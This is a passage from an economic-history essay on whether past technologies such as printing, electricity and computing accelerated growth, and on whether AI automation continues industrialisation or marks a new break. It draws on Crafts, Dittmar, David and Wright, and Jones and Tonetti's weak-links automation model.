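Workers saw little of the early gains. Allen called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Carl Benedikt Frey, who treats the episode as a warning about AI, reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%.

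Crafts uses newer data and finds a smaller gap between growth in output and growth in wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 16% and workers' purchasing power by 12%. By 1840 the increases since 1770 were 44% and 27%, and after that wages largely caught up. Workers' share of national income was about the same in 1860 as in 1770, roughly 60%. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

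Allen estimated that labour's share of income fell to 44%. Much of his disagreement with Crafts is about prices. Cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper, so wages rose faster relative to the prices of what workers produced than relative to their cost of living. Labour's share depends on the prices of what workers produce, and Crafts had figures for these that were not available to Allen. Crafts's estimate for 1860 is also close to independent ones.

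Some workers suffered badly even though the average was stable. Handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805 because mechanised spinning had given them plenty of cheap yarn. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day as their pay collapsed.

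Population growth was probably the main reason wages grew slowly overall. The population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, up from 0.36% over the previous seventy years. Crafts estimates that the older economy could have absorbed growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling, and that the additional people would have cut wages in that economy by about a quarter. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the pause in wage growth to population growth.

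Early industrialisation resembled the spread of farming in that most of the gains went into supporting more people. An observer in 1820 would have had good reason to expect the usual Malthusian outcome, in which population growth eventually cancels any rise in living standards.

### What set growth off

If productivity began to rise around 1600, no invention of the 1760s can have been the original cause. The same objection applies to Douglass North and Barry Weingast's well-known argument that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by strengthening Parliament against the Crown, which made property secure. In the simplest version of the English estimates, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It then grew by 4.5% a decade, barely faster than the 4.2% a decade of the previous forty years.

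Other institutional changes came earlier. Royal courts had been helping farmers secure ownership of their land since the twelfth century, and serfdom collapsed after the Black Death. Robinson questions whether a start in 1600 contradicts the institutional explanation. That date seems to count only against versions that depend on the events of 1688.

In earlier work, Robinson, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson combined institutions with trade. They argued that Atlantic commerce enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them in the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. The timing fits reasonably well, since London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of trade, and merchants founded the East India Company in 1600.

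Allen attributes Britain's inventions to its prices. By the eighteenth century, British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so it was profitable to develop machines that saved labour and burned coal. Businesses elsewhere had less reason to develop them. The history of steam supports the idea that prices guide invention, since engineers pioneered fuel-saving high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where coal for the tin mines was very expensive. However, Allen thinks British wages were high because of growth in the seventeenth century, so his account explains why British inventors chose machines and coal better than it explains why growth began.

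These explanations don't exclude one another, and data from England alone can't show which mattered most. The Netherlands is a partial comparison, since it also had extensive trade and institutions that favoured commerce, but historians count its golden age among the bursts of growth that faded. Trade and good institutions may have been enough to start growth but not to sustain it.

### Why growth did not fade

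Innovation is ancient, as the Nobel Prize Committee's *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) points out, but it has sustained growth only in the last two centuries. This is partly because better technology no longer had to support an ever larger population on the same land.

This Malthusian pressure had always acted slowly in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income added only three to six percentage points to population growth per decade, and that the population took more than a century to recover half of what it had lost to a plague. Steady productivity growth could therefore keep wages above their old level for a long time. Growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold if land had remained as important to production as it was before industrialisation. If land had been only as important as it was in 1860, wages would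 have risen nineteenfold, even if rising incomes had continued to speed up population growth.

Birth rates began to fall late in the nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that education had become more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each, and that women had gained more say within marriage. The decline came much too late to explain the acceleration, but it meant that later gains mostly raised incomes.

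Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that people kept finding new ways to raise productivity because science and technology began to improve each other. Neither coal nor smaller families can explain why the improvements continued. Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the industrial revolution, craftsmen often had a method that worked but no theory to help them improve it. They could also waste years on projects that a good theory would have ruled out, such as turning other metals into gold.

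Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, uses the steam engine as an example of science helping technology. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke then invented a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin had a model steam engine by 1707. Technology also helped science, as when Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of 1830 allowed researchers to see bacteria clearly. Mokyr contrasts this feedback with the gains from trade and better institutions, which run into diminishing returns because, for example, a country can remove a trade barrier only once.

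Mokyr also thinks Britain needed skilled artisans who could turn designs into working products, and a society that let new methods displace old ones. Parliament helped because it gave established interests fewer chances to block change and more to compromise.

One objection to Mokyr's theory is that many early inventions owed little to science. Econlib gives the example of the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed by tinkering. The theory is more convincing for the nineteenth century. Crafts notes that engineers put much more effort into high-pressure steam after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

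Patents show a similar pattern. Among English patents from 1702 to 1841, half of the most important 0.5% date from before 1795, while half of all patents came after 1823. A few breakthroughs seem to have led to many smaller improvements, as Mokyr's theory predicts. But the theory is hard to test against growth figures because, as Bouscasse and colleagues observe, it is unclear exactly when growth should have begun if the theory is right.

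### Was this runaway growth?

The English and then British growth rate kept rising for about two and a half centuries, then levelled off. The table gives Crafts's estimates for Britain in percent per year.

| Period | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 1873–1899 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 1899–1913 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

Crafts warns against reading too much into the last row, because statistical tests show at most a slight weakening in the trend. There is also no sign of further acceleration, even though steam power was still spreading and electricity had arrived.

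Longer series for income per person give the same impression. The Nobel Prize background describes the growth rate as remarkably stable. At 1.5% a year, income rises about twentyfold in two centuries, so if the growth rate had doubled each time income doubled, it would also have risen about twentyfold. A much weaker feedback is harder to exclude. If each doubling of income had raised the growth rate by only a tenth, the rate would have risen from about 1.2% to 1.8% over the two centuries. However, growth has slowed in recent decades, which is evidence against even this weaker feedback.

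World growth could keep accelerating after British growth had levelled off, because other countries were still industrialising. The spread of farming had the same effect on world population.

Mokyr says that the feedback between science and technology "possibly diverges", which would mean runaway growth. Steady growth also requires feedback. When an economy grows by 1.5% every year, each year's gain is larger than the last, so earlier discoveries must be helping people make later ones. For growth to run away, that help would have to increase faster than the economy itself. Mokyr acknowledges evidence that some discoveries, such as new drugs, are becoming harder to make, though he thinks better scientific tools can make them easier again. If the two effects roughly cancel out, growth stays steady.

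Writers on AI use "singularity" for a point at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Bactra, 2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the industrial revolution already fits this description. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, and people found themselves inside the vast, inhuman information-processing systems of markets and bureaucracies. He thinks this singularity was over by the end of 1918.

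Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues by contrast that no past transition was strictly a singularity, because societies eventually brought each one under control with new norms and institutions. He and Shalizi define "singularity" differently. Shalizi is right that industrialisation was as disorienting as the word suggests, but it wasn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, in which growth heads towards infinity.

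Shalizi's end date of 1918 is also too early if we measure by living standards. De Long, taking up Shalizi's idea, divides the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. If income had grown steadily at 1.5% a year from 1820, it would have been about four times its 1820 level by 1918 and twenty times by 2020. Roughly four-fifths of the increase would then have come after 1918.

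## Writing, printing, electricity and computers

Farming and industrialisation are famous partly because growth changed around the time people adopted them, so anyone who looks only at such technologies will find that important technologies go with faster growth. A fair test also needs technologies that people used as widely and that led to as many further inventions, but that nobody remembers as the start of a new era.

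### How often new technologies coincide with faster growth

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies. The table sorts them by date and shows what happened to growth at the time, using world population before 1500 and the leading economies after that.

| Period | Technologies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 9000–7000 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting | Much faster than in the ice age |
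| 4000–1200 BC | Wheel, writing, bronze, iron | No clear change |
| Early Middle Ages | Water wheel | No clear change |
| 1400s and 1500s | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | English productivity starts rising around 1600 |
| Late 1700s to mid-1800s | Factories, steam engine, railways, iron steamship | Rises in Britain |
| Late 1800s | Internal combustion engine, electricity | Roughly steady |
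| Since 1900 | Car, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production (making goods with minimal stocks and waste), internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology | Roughly steady |

Seven of the 24 technologies date from a time of lasting acceleration, and the sailing ship and the printing press came about a century before one. The other 15 coincide with no lasting acceleration. Seven is a generous count, because smelting can't have done much to feed early farmers and steam came too late to have started Britain's acceleration. All seven belong to two episodes, farming and industrialisation.

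The number of general-purpose technologies depends on the criteria for including them. Bekar and colleagues accept a technology with a single use if most of the economy relies on it, so the printing press and the sailing ship qualify. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that with lists this long "the concept may be getting out of hand", and suggest that some entries are branches of others. Even if we merged the car and the aeroplane with the internal combustion engine, and the internet with the computer, there would still be many more technologies than accelerations in growth.

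### Writing and printing

Writing appeared between about 3400 and 3200 BC. By the standard estimates, world population was 7 million in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, so it doubled about every thousand years both before and after writing appeared. These estimates are mostly guesswork, and a modest change in growth could easily go undetected. Few people could read, and writing spread along with states and cities, so its effect would be hard to isolate even with good figures.

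The evidence about printing is much better. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet economists have detected no effect of printing on national productivity or income per person.

In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) looked for an effect in individual cities instead. He used population as a measure of prosperity, because successful cities attracted migrants, and compared cities that had a press by 1500 with those that did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with a press grew by about 20 percentage points more. By 1800 this lead had shrunk to 7 points.

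The simple comparison is misleading because printers preferred large cities, which generally grew more slowly. Dittmar therefore adjusted for each city's initial size, ports, navigable rivers, universities, political status and security of property. After these adjustments, a city with an early press was about 21% larger in 1600 than a similar city without one, and about 35% larger in 1800. In the century before 1500, the cities with early presses had grown only slightly faster than others, and the difference could be due to chance.

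Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to flourish for reasons missing from the data. To address this, Dittmar relies on the secrecy of the technology. Casting durable type took a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody is known to have published instructions until 1540. Almost all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz affected growth only by making an early press more likely, the extra growth of nearby cities can be used to estimate the effect of the presses.

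This method gives a much larger effect, 78% by 1600, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to a tripling. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gives no clear result, which suggests that Mainz was special. But Dittmar's test for an earlier advantage is weak. Cities near Mainz also tended to grow faster between 1400 and 1500, and their advantage was larger then than in the following century. He treats this as no relationship because the estimate is imprecise, and an earlier version of the study, which compared cities within the same country, pointed the other way. The 21% estimate seems safer than the 78%.

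Most of the gain went to ports. Among cities with population figures for every century, ports with presses grew to roughly four times the size of comparable ports without them, while inland printing cities had no clear advantage. The comparison includes only 16 ports with presses, so the exact figure is unreliable. Dittmar attributes the ports' growth to printers selling merchants the books they needed for long-distance trade, such as textbooks on interest and currency conversion and, from 1494, a guide to double-entry bookkeeping. The benefits stayed local because books were expensive to move. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

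Cities could gain this much without any visible change in national growth. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by drawing people away from other places, usually villages. The cities were also a small part of the economy. The 135 early printing cities with population figures had about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500, out of roughly 80 million Europeans. An extra 21% amounts to about 700,000 people, or less than 1% of Europe's population. Even if each had doubled their output by moving, European output in 1600 would have been about 1% higher, or about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year.

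The comparison between cities with and without presses could miss some of printing's benefits, because a discovery that spread to every city would help both. In this way, printing may have helped start English growth around 1600 and the science that later industry drew on. Printing also did harm, because printers spread the ideas of the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed emptied many prosperous cities in Germany.

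Even locally, printing looks more like a one-off gain than a lasting acceleration. In Dittmar's century-by-century estimates, the advantage is statistically clear only between 1500 and 1600. Printers used much the same methods until 1800, and book prices fell only slowly after their early collapse.

### Why factories took decades to electrify

Electricity had a visible effect on American manufacturing as a whole, but only after a long delay. Productivity in the sector grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before the First World War, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth picked up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

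The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, regardless of their place in the production process. The first factories to use electric motors kept most of this arrangement. In what engineers called group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that still powered several machines, which saved some energy.

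The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order workers used them. Materials moved faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest. But owners had to build a new factory to get all these benefits, and their old ones still worked. David and Wright argue that scrapping a serviceable plant was usually unprofitable until the 1920s, when investment boomed. Power had also become cheaper after regional utilities built large central stations. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

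According to the IMF (2025), other technologies also require reorganisation. Steam required workers to move into factories, and computers require firms to change how they handle administration.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration to the United States stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use less labour and to keep experienced workers. Other manufacturers were also copying Henry Ford's assembly line, a separate invention that worked better with electric motors. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much of it would have happened without electricity.

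The surge was also much smaller outside manufacturing. Productivity rose by 76% over the decade in manufacturing, but by 22% in the private economy as a whole and by 14% in farming. David and Wright think the surge began an era of high productivity growth that lasted into the 1970s. Half a century is much longer than a one-off adjustment to new factory buildings would have taken, but the growth rate then fell again.

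### Computing compared with steam and electricity

By the 1980s economists were asking why computers had not produced a similar surge. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, said the computer age could be seen "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts compared computing in the United States from 1974 to 2000 with steam in Britain from 1780 to 1860 and electricity in the United States from 1899 to 1929. He concluded that computing had already contributed a relatively large amount before 1995, and that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

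His study of steam gives figures for computing, including software and telecommunications equipment. The table shows contributions to growth in output per worker in American business outside farming, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Computing | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 2.43 |

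Steam never contributed more than about 0.4 percentage points to growth in Britain. Part of the difference between steam and computing is statistical, because American statisticians treat a faster computer at the same price as a price cut, and nobody has adjusted the price of steam engines as fully. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution, which would still be larger than steam's without it. Computing also had its main effect sooner. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations, and steam took about twice as long.

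Computing accounts for all of the acceleration in the table, since the other contributions hardly changed. But the acceleration was brief, and American productivity growth slowed again in the 2000s. As with steam, the figures don't show how fast output would have grown without the technology.

### Steady growth in the leading economies

If technologies like these had permanently accelerated growth, the leading economies should be growing much faster now than in the nineteenth century. Roodman reports that income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and describes growth in the leading Western economies as remarkably steady. At 1.7% a year, income doubles about every 41 years and rises 29-fold in two centuries. If electricity had permanently added half a percentage point to that rate in the 1920s, and computing another half point in the 1990s, US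 income per head would now be growing by 2.7% a year, a pace the country has not sustained.

One interpretation is that new technologies keep growth going as the possibilities of older ones run out. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. They expect general-purpose technologies to raise it for longer, because these technologies lead to further inventions. The computing figures fit this interpretation. Without computing's contribution, output per worker would have grown by only about 0.7% a year from 1974 to 1990, unless other investment had taken its place.

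The other interpretation is that growth depends on many smaller improvements, and the famous technologies play a minor part. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished "yeast" growth, in which productivity rises across the whole economy, from "mushroom" growth, in which it rises in scattered places. He found that American growth in the 1970s and 1980s was mushroom-like, with "1001 different causes". David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s was yeast-like. A single technology may therefore dominate for a decade or so and matter much less at other times.

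The first interpretation seems more persuasive for electricity and computing, whose contributions are large enough to measure. But it does not explain why new technologies arrive at just the rate that keeps growth in income per head near 1.7% a year, and Roodman knows of no simple theory that does. The economist Charles Jones proposes that steady growth ultimately comes from a growing population, because more people have more ideas. However, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per head grew at its average rate in both decades, total output growth fell from about 4.6% to 2.4% a year, the opposite of runaway growth. Roodman adds that, without a good theory, it is hard to rule out that the steady growth is temporary.

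### Did later industrial revolutions double world growth?

For the world as a whole, however, growth does seem to have accelerated. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate from Maddison's data that growth in world income per head rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the second industrial revolution, which they date to about 1870–1914, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the third, the digital revolution since 1970. They use these increases to justify a scenario in which AI raises growth to 4.1% a year by 2100.

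The first doubling could have happened without any acceleration in the leading economies. If a third of world output came from countries whose income per head was growing by 1.7% a year, and the rest stagnated, world income per head would grow by roughly 0.6% a year. If industrialisation then spread until such countries produced 70% of output, the world rate would double to about 1.2%. The actual history was more complicated, but many countries did begin to industrialise in the late nineteenth century, while American growth per head stayed near its long-run average.

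The second doubling has a more basic problem, because it starts from 1.20%, which can't describe the decades just before 1970. In Maddison's 2001 figures, world income per head grew by about 2.9% a year during the post-war boom between 1950 and 1973, then by about 1.3% a year until 1998. Growth therefore fell by more than half in the first decades of the digital revolution.

Much of that boom was also catch-up growth. World income per head can grow faster than 1.7% for long only if other countries are gaining on the United States or the United States speeds up. Roodman notes that Japan's rapid growth proved temporary, as one would expect of a country adopting methods already developed elsewhere. If American growth is a fair guide to the leading economies, almost all the lasting rise in world growth per head since the mid-nineteenth century came from industrialisation reaching more people.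 Electricity and computers helped the countries that were catching up, which is different from making the leading economies grow faster.

Ye and colleagues also compare three increases that aren't all in the same quantity. For the first industrial revolution they use Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates of English productivity, and for the other two they use world income per head. The factors are similar, at 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1, but that similarity is weak evidence that industrial revolutions have a typical effect on growth.

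### Whether the concept is needed

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that historians need the idea of a general-purpose technology. In passages from 2011 that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that an invention with one use, such as the cotton gin, can greatly raise productivity, while one with many uses, such as the felt-tipped pen, may hardly matter. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. He thinks economists have misread the history of electricity by concentrating on the dynamo, when the steam turbine was the critical step towards commercial power.

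Bekar and colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify, because it has many close substitutes. Other useful categories also lack sharp boundaries. Economists distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, although no exact number of firms separates the two. Bekar and colleagues accept that no single machine was the decisive step for electricity, and define the technology as the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing power, which develops over time.

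These answers are reasonable for studying how inventions depend on one another, but less useful for predicting growth. Bekar and colleagues agree that other inventions can have some of the same effects as general-purpose technologies. They also say that only the early theories required a slowdown and then a surge, and that economists had designed them to do so. Later models are compatible with a surge, a slowdown or neither.

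## Is automation a part of industrialisation or a new break?

Electricity and computers let machines take over much work, yet neither permanently raised growth in the leading economies. Some economists think the same may be true of AI, because they see it as a continuation of automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines that began with factories. On this view, AI is a late stage of the industrial era rather than the next transition after farming and industry.

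### The argument for continuity

According to this argument, industrialisation consisted largely of moving tasks from people to machines, and AI moves more of them. AI would therefore belong to the industrial era and give no independent reason to expect a new era of faster growth.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) come close to stating the premises. They call AI "the latest form of automation" and place it in line with combine harvesters and welding robots. Jones (2026) presents the conclusion as one of two scenarios in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a talk in May. In the "business as usual" scenario, AI may be just the latest great idea that keeps growth from slowing, since US income per person has grown by about 2% a year through 150 years of automation. Jones calls this scenario pessimistic but possible.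 In the other, AI speeds up growth dramatically.

Robin Hanson makes a similar case about jobs in *This Time Isn't Different*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson, who left academic research to work on AI during an earlier boom, writes that such booms have come every few decades for centuries. Each time, people predicted that machines would soon put everyone out of work, but machines went on displacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate. He denies that recent automation is a sign of a new era, though he doesn't rule one out, since his own growth modes extrapolate to an economy that doubles in weeks.

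Hanson also explains how machines can improve exponentially while displacing workers slowly. Suppose the easiest job to automate needs machines of a certain ability, the hardest needs machines 10<sup>20</sup> times better, and the rest are spread evenly across those twenty factors of ten. If machines become ten times better every decade, they take over 5% of jobs per decade.

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) looked for signs of a faster change. Hanson had argued in a post, *Automation*, that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so a coming one should already be visible. The paper used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Wages and employment predicted automation to some extent, but added little to what 25 job features already predicted. According to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, which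 summarises the published version, the best model for predicting which jobs were automated did not change over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated also showed no predictable change in pay or employment.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as endangered. It found little sign that job losses had accelerated since 1999 or that its projections to 2029 contained a structural break. Both studies are good evidence against claims that an automation revolution was under way in the 2010s, though neither measured economic growth. Scholl and Hanson's data also end before chatbots could write software, and projections based on past trends tend to continue those trends.

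The two premises seem fair, although the first needs a small qualification because British industrialisation depended on coal as well as on replacing workers. Which era automation belongs to is partly a matter of labels. A forum post, *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, treats computerisation as an era of its own, with AI as its equivalent of the assembly line. Whichever label we choose, the conclusion about growth also requires assuming that automation will go on affecting growth as it has so far.

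### Weak links

Economists study automation by treating production as a long list of tasks. Some tasks can't easily be replaced by more of the others. For example, a car maker with unlimited tyres but few engines can sell few cars. Jones, whose journal article is summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), calls such tasks weak links. The summary gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

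The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If a task's price rises by 1% relative to other tasks and people respond by using 0.5% less of it relative to those tasks, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, people need all tasks in fixed proportions. At one or above, no task is essential, and unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited.

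With an elasticity of 0.5 and equally important tasks, the formula for total output is simple:

1 / total output = the average of 1 / (output of each task)

Suppose an economy has 100 such tasks, with one worker on each and an output of 100 from every task. Total output is then 100. Now machines make half the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1 / output falls to zero, so the average of 1 / output across all tasks halves and total output doubles to 200. The 50 displaced workers can then join the other 50, which doubles the output of each remaining task and raises total output to 400. Further improvements in the machines don't raise it any more, because the tasks they do are already unlimited.

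Jones and Tonetti now prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which means weak links limit output even more. The table extends the example to larger shares of tasks, assuming that workers always move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks automated | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 400 | 270 |
| 75% | 1,600 | 725 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2,700 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | 72,000 |
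| 100% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to estimate what AI could add today. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3. They assume that mental work makes up half of paid work, or a third of the economy. Automating all of it, so that its supply became unlimited, would raise output by about 19% with an elasticity of 0.3.

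That figure applies if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to physical work and were as productive as the people already doing it, the gain would be about 48% by the same formula. Retraining every accountant as an electrician would take a long time, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures. Either way, it is a one-off gain, but spread over a decade, 48% would add about four percentage points to annual growth.

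The case for an elasticity below one is fairly strong. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of research on how easily capital replaces labour, which found an average estimate of 0.3, and other recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that a computer chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

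However, the elasticity may change. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of automation by computer vision, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and falls below one as automation spreads. Gains would then come easily at first, but weak links would limit them later.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti applied this framework to American business between 1950 and 2023. Most of the figures they needed were in official statistics, but nobody had measured what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, so they asked ChatGPT. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far each one had been automated over time. By its estimates, machines performed 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

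People therefore gave up about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks is 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3% a year. Automation therefore accounts for all of this growth, and people getting better at particular tasks accounts for roughly none. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because, they suggest, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or solving equations than a graduate in 1950 was.

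They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. This difference produced most of the growth. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to growth at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

To measure that gain, they calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on a new task. The work that machines did in 1950 would have become so cheap that the economy would have spent almost nothing on it, so making it cheaper still would hardly have helped. Productivity growth, which actually averaged 1.2% a year, would have been 87% lower.

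This is the best available evidence for the first premise of the continuity argument, at least for the period since 1950, but Jones and Tonetti call their work preliminary and warn that the numbers may change, as they already have. In January 2026, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that freezing automation would have eliminated 134% of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March version of their work.

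The figure also depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If that estimate was twice the true rate, the difference between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, and freezing automation might have had almost no effect. Other sources of productivity growth could then account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points. ChatGPT was told to list only tasks that people already did in 1950, so work that appeared later, such as repairing computers, counts only as a new way of doing an old task. A list that included new kinds of human work might well show slower automation. In January, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the key "weak link" in their results.

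### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then used their model to project future growth. In their main case, AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, and growth accelerates so slowly that nobody would notice for decades. They also simulated a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table compares three versions of the results.

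| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output per person by 2040, if AI continues the past | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Extra output per person by 2060, if AI continues the past | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, if all machines improve like computers | Not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The extra output is relative to a future in which growth stays constant. An additional 19% over forty years amounts to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

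If AI resembles the fastest-improving machine of the past, growth in the March version is hyperbolic, with income becoming infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The same model produces only a barely visible acceleration if AI resembles the average past machine.

Even in the slow case, the model doesn't predict that growth will stay at its current rate. Its three runs use different assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually take over every task, growth runs away. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate of human improvement. In the third run, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. All three paths look alike for the next 75 years, so we couldn't use economic data from the twentieth century, or from most of the twenty-first, to work out which one we are on.

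### When the last tasks go

The last step of the continuity argument is wrong because, as the model shows, a single process can run at a constant speed and still affect growth very differently at different stages.

If machines take over exactly one task every year in the earlier example of an economy with 100 tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by about 2% in the first year, as workers from the automated task spread over the other 99. Output grows by 4% in the fifty-first year, as the number of human tasks drops from 50 to 49, and by 23% in the ninety-first, as it drops from ten to nine. The technology has not changed, and a historian could correctly describe the whole century as one continuous process of automation.

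American growth hasn't sped up in this way because, by ChatGPT's estimates, the share of all tasks automated each year has fallen, from about 0.9% between 1950 and 1975 to 0.4% after 2000. Machines took over a similar fraction of the remaining tasks each year, which produces steady growth.

Future growth then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining fifth of tasks. Suppose that share falls from 19% to 5% and the machines doing everything else can produce effectively unlimited output. With an elasticity of 0.3, output per worker would rise about 8.5-fold, even if people got no better at the tasks they kept. The table shows how much growth this implies at different speeds of automation.

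| Speed of automation | Years until people do 5% of tasks | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, as since 1950 | 78 | 2.8% |
| 0.4% of all tasks a year, as since 2000 | 36 | 6% |
| Nearly everything within a decade | 10 | 24% |

The first two rows extend the same history in different ways, and either could fairly be called business as usual. Hanson's argument about evenly spread abilities supports the second row because it implies that machines take over a constant number of jobs each decade. On his assumptions, growth does not stay slow and steady, even though jobs are displaced slowly and steadily until the last one.

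Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor makes the optimists' case in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

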